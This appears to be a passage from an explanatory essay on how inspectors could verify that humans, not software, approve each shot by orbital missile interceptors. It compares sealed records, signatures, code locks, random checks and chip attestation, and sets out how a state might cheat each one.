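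The state keeps the engagement record, which includes what was on the officer's screen, a video of the officer's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes from the physical keys that the officer and the commander carry.

Suppose the rocket turns out to have carried a Russian satellite, and Russia complains. Inspectors ask for the record, take its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the console's glass box. If the two match, nobody has edited the record. The inspectors then check the signature and confirm that the approval came before the engine started. If the United States had taken a separate fingerprint of each part of the record, it could show them the times and the signature but withhold the sensor data.

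Gubrud and Altmann expect inspectors to visit the glass boxes regularly and download their data, but they cannot visit a box in orbit, and the interceptor's box would not survive the collision. So inspectors would have to examine the boxes before launch, and the interceptor would have to transmit its data before impact.

An orbital defence might also go decades without a real engagement, so inspectors would have to check records of exercises and alerts. Patton and Podvig suggest choosing silos with random numbers that the University of Chile publishes, so that the state cannot influence the choice. The same method would work for records. If a country held 400 exercises in a year and left out human approval in 40 of them, inspectors who checked 20 records at random would find at least one of the 40 nearly nine times in ten. Random checks would catch careless or routine violations, but a government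 planning to deceive inspectors would make sure every exercise followed the rules.

Gubrud and Altmann consider their scheme sufficient for autonomous weapons aimed at people and "nonstrategic" military targets, but expect that strategic weapons like these may need stronger measures. Their treaty would also allow some supervised automatic defences against incoming projectiles when people cannot react in time. An interceptor over North Korea fits that exception poorly, because the rocket below it may be carrying a satellite.

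### Where the scheme could fail

A state could deposit the fingerprint of one program and fly another. It might hide a second computer in the satellite, or keep an automatic version ready to upload. The best technical safeguard is a chip that takes the fingerprint of whatever software and settings are running, signs it and broadcasts it every hour. Many ordinary computers contain chips that do something similar. If the broadcast changed or stopped, other countries would know within the hour, much sooner than if they had to wait to open records after a war. But if hundreds of interceptors stopped broadcasting during a crisis, rival states might assume that an attack was about to begin.

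Inspectors would also have to trust the chip. The state could bring two complete control units for each satellite and let the inspectors choose one to fly and one to take apart. If the state had tampered with one unit in every pair for ten satellites, it would escape detection about once in a thousand times. If it had tampered with one unit for only one satellite, it would escape detection half the time. These figures assume that the inspectors recognize tampering when they see it, which is far from certain with a modern chip.

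Gubrud and Altmann add in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that national intelligence should reveal any banned activity large enough to pose a significant strategic threat. In the 2013 paper they argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. This argument works well for a swarm of tank-hunting robots, but it is weaker for an orbital interceptor, because the automatic and human-approved versions use the same sensors, engine and guidance. Engineers could test the interceptor openly with human approval and try the automatic setting in a simulator.

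Forgery is easier to manage. After an automatic shot goes wrong, officials might want to forge a record of human approval. The console could immediately send a digital fingerprint of each approval record to the treaty organization, so that nobody could write the record afterwards. It could also include the latest public random number in the record. The Chilean service and others like it publish a new number every 30 or 60 seconds, so nobody could have prepared the record much more than a minute earlier. A rival's infrared satellites would provide a separate check on when the rocket took off.

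A computer could still hold the officer's key and sign during the engagement. Software can also now generate a convincing video of hands on a console, which was much harder in 2013. Cryptography can't solve either problem well, so inspectors would need unannounced visits and witnesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that whistleblower programmes can help verify many kinds of rules. It would be difficult to hide for years that a control room lacked its required crew.

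A real officer may also approve a shot without judging it, and a signature doesn't show whether they did. Inspectors could look at how long officers take to decide and how often they refuse. They could also ask for exercises that include harmless rockets, without the crew being warned. If a crew approved shots at 19 of 20 simulated weather rockets, human approval would clearly be preventing few mistaken shots. The state could train a special crew for the inspectors, so the inspectors would have to choose which shift to test.

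Signatures also leave open whether advance authorization counts as a human decision. An order signed twelve hours earlier has as valid a signature as an approval given at 75 seconds. Inspectors could tell the two apart from the record, but the treaty would have to specify whether both count. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on machine assessment or processed data. No boost-phase defence could meet that standard, because everything an officer knows about a rising rocket in its first minute has come through software.

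Generals would probably object first that the records disclose too much. A complete record would show how soon the sensors detected the rocket, how the software identified it and how long the crew waited. An attacker could use this to design better decoys or a missile that burns out sooner. The state could reply by showing inspectors only the times and signatures, after a delay of some months, and by using invented sensor data in exercises. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who broke into the treaty organization's database would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the fingerprints, but the time stamps beside them would reveal when the defence was on alert. The state could hide this by depositing meaningless fingerprints at regular intervals.

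If a country proves that its officers take 30 seconds to decide, it also tells an attacker that its defence takes 30 seconds longer to respond. This disclosure seems unavoidable.

### Locks, limits, distances and reaction times

An interceptor could stay locked until it receives a code from the ground. The United States has fitted code locks to nuclear weapons since the 1960s. A lock is stronger than a record because it prevents an unauthorized shot instead of documenting it. But if an enemy jams the link, the interceptor cannot fire, which many officers would regard as a serious weakness. An essay in The Space Review calls for building hardware locks into autonomous spacecraft from the start and keeping a secure log of every decision they make while out of contact. The spacecraft's own chain of command would audit that log, not foreign inspectors.

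A lock alone does not prove that a person decided on each shot, because a computer in the command centre could send the code as soon as a sensor reported a launch, or an officer could unlock the entire constellation for a week. Engineers could reduce this risk by giving each interceptor its own code, valid for about a minute and derived from the officer's signed approval. The interceptor then could not fire without a record of that approval. Inspectors could also examine a lock more easily than a million lines of software before the interceptor was launched, provided they could confirm that no wire bypassed it. Of the arrangements compared here, a lock combined with sealed records appears to offer the best evidence of human control.

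Limits on numbers are much easier to check, at least for satellites, but they don't directly show whether a human decides to fire. A low limit can also make automatic fire more tempting. The size of a constellation can still be a clue. By the earlier estimate, allowing 30 seconds for a decision roughly doubles the number of interceptors needed. If a government claimed to allow that time but had only enough interceptors for an immediate response, either its defence would have large gaps or its claim would be false. Rivals would need to know the interceptors' speed to make this calculation.

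Keep-out distances help protect satellites because radars and telescopes can measure them and they give people time to decide. Critics object that an exclusive zone around a satellite amounts to claiming part of space, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Another problem is that most surveillance networks lose a satellite when it starts to manoeuvre, and in high orbits they may need hours or days to find it again, according to Patton and Podvig. The slow craft in the earlier example, which takes 83 minutes to arrive, could reach its target before anyone found it. Patton and Podvig suggest that owners publish orbital data for such craft and perhaps announce manoeuvres beforehand. Planet and Starlink already publish their satellites' orbits.

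A fast reaction can show that a system is automated. If an interceptor starts its engine half a second after the first sensor reading, nobody has considered that particular target. A slow response is much weaker evidence that a human decided, because a programmer can make the software wait 30 seconds.

If a government used a fake delay to pretend it had human approval, the delay would reduce the system's reach in a real attack as much as a genuine one. The government would lose most of the military benefit of automation. But the delay sacrifices nothing in a test, and outsiders would see little besides peacetime tests.

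### What exists and what is only proposed

Satellite tracking, silo inspections and telemetry exchanges have all been used in practice, and fingerprints and signatures protect ordinary computer systems, but nobody appears to have combined these methods to verify human control of a weapon. Gubrud and Altmann call their design a "conceptual sketch". Patton and Podvig outline field experiments on empty silos, storage sites and satellite tracking but report no results. Their satellite experiment would test whether outsiders can confirm an orbit that a company has published, which does not require access to software.

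Much of the growing research on verifying agreements on artificial intelligence concerns the large models that companies train in data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) roughly estimates how feasible various methods are and how long they would take to develop, and describes the research as "nascent". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a programme at a US national laboratory to develop verification tools, including mechanisms built into chips that could monitor compliance in real time. Such a chip might eventually help to show what software an interceptor is running, but the paper does not report a working device.

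Some of these methods would not work for interceptors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that limits on computing power might one day support verifiable agreements, if research confirms that they reduce military risks. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. A program that fires at any hot object rising from North Korea could run on a cheap processor, so counting advanced chips would not reveal it.

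The 2026 paper calls for several parties to verify military systems together, whereas current commitments on AI mostly rely on companies or governments verifying themselves. The parties would need to agree which components to examine and how to protect secrets, and to define the banned capabilities precisely. The paper describes human oversight as critical until they have such definitions.

Governments could start keeping better records for their own use without waiting for a treaty. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* proposes that the Pentagon require such records in its contracts for systems that make important decisions automatically. Each system would record its observations and confidence levels, the options it considered and their scores, the software version, and the authority under which it acted. The essay rejects explanations that a second AI model produces afterwards,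 because they may be plausible without being true.

Such records would help the congressional committees that oversee section 224, which now have no obvious way to tell whether a command system could fire by itself. The records would be easier to produce if the Pentagon bought the decision software as a separate component, as Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend. Foreign inspectors could later receive fingerprints of the records without seeing their contents. The Space Force is writing Golden Dome's requirements in 2026. According to the essay, adding such a rule now would cost far less than changing the system once it is in service.
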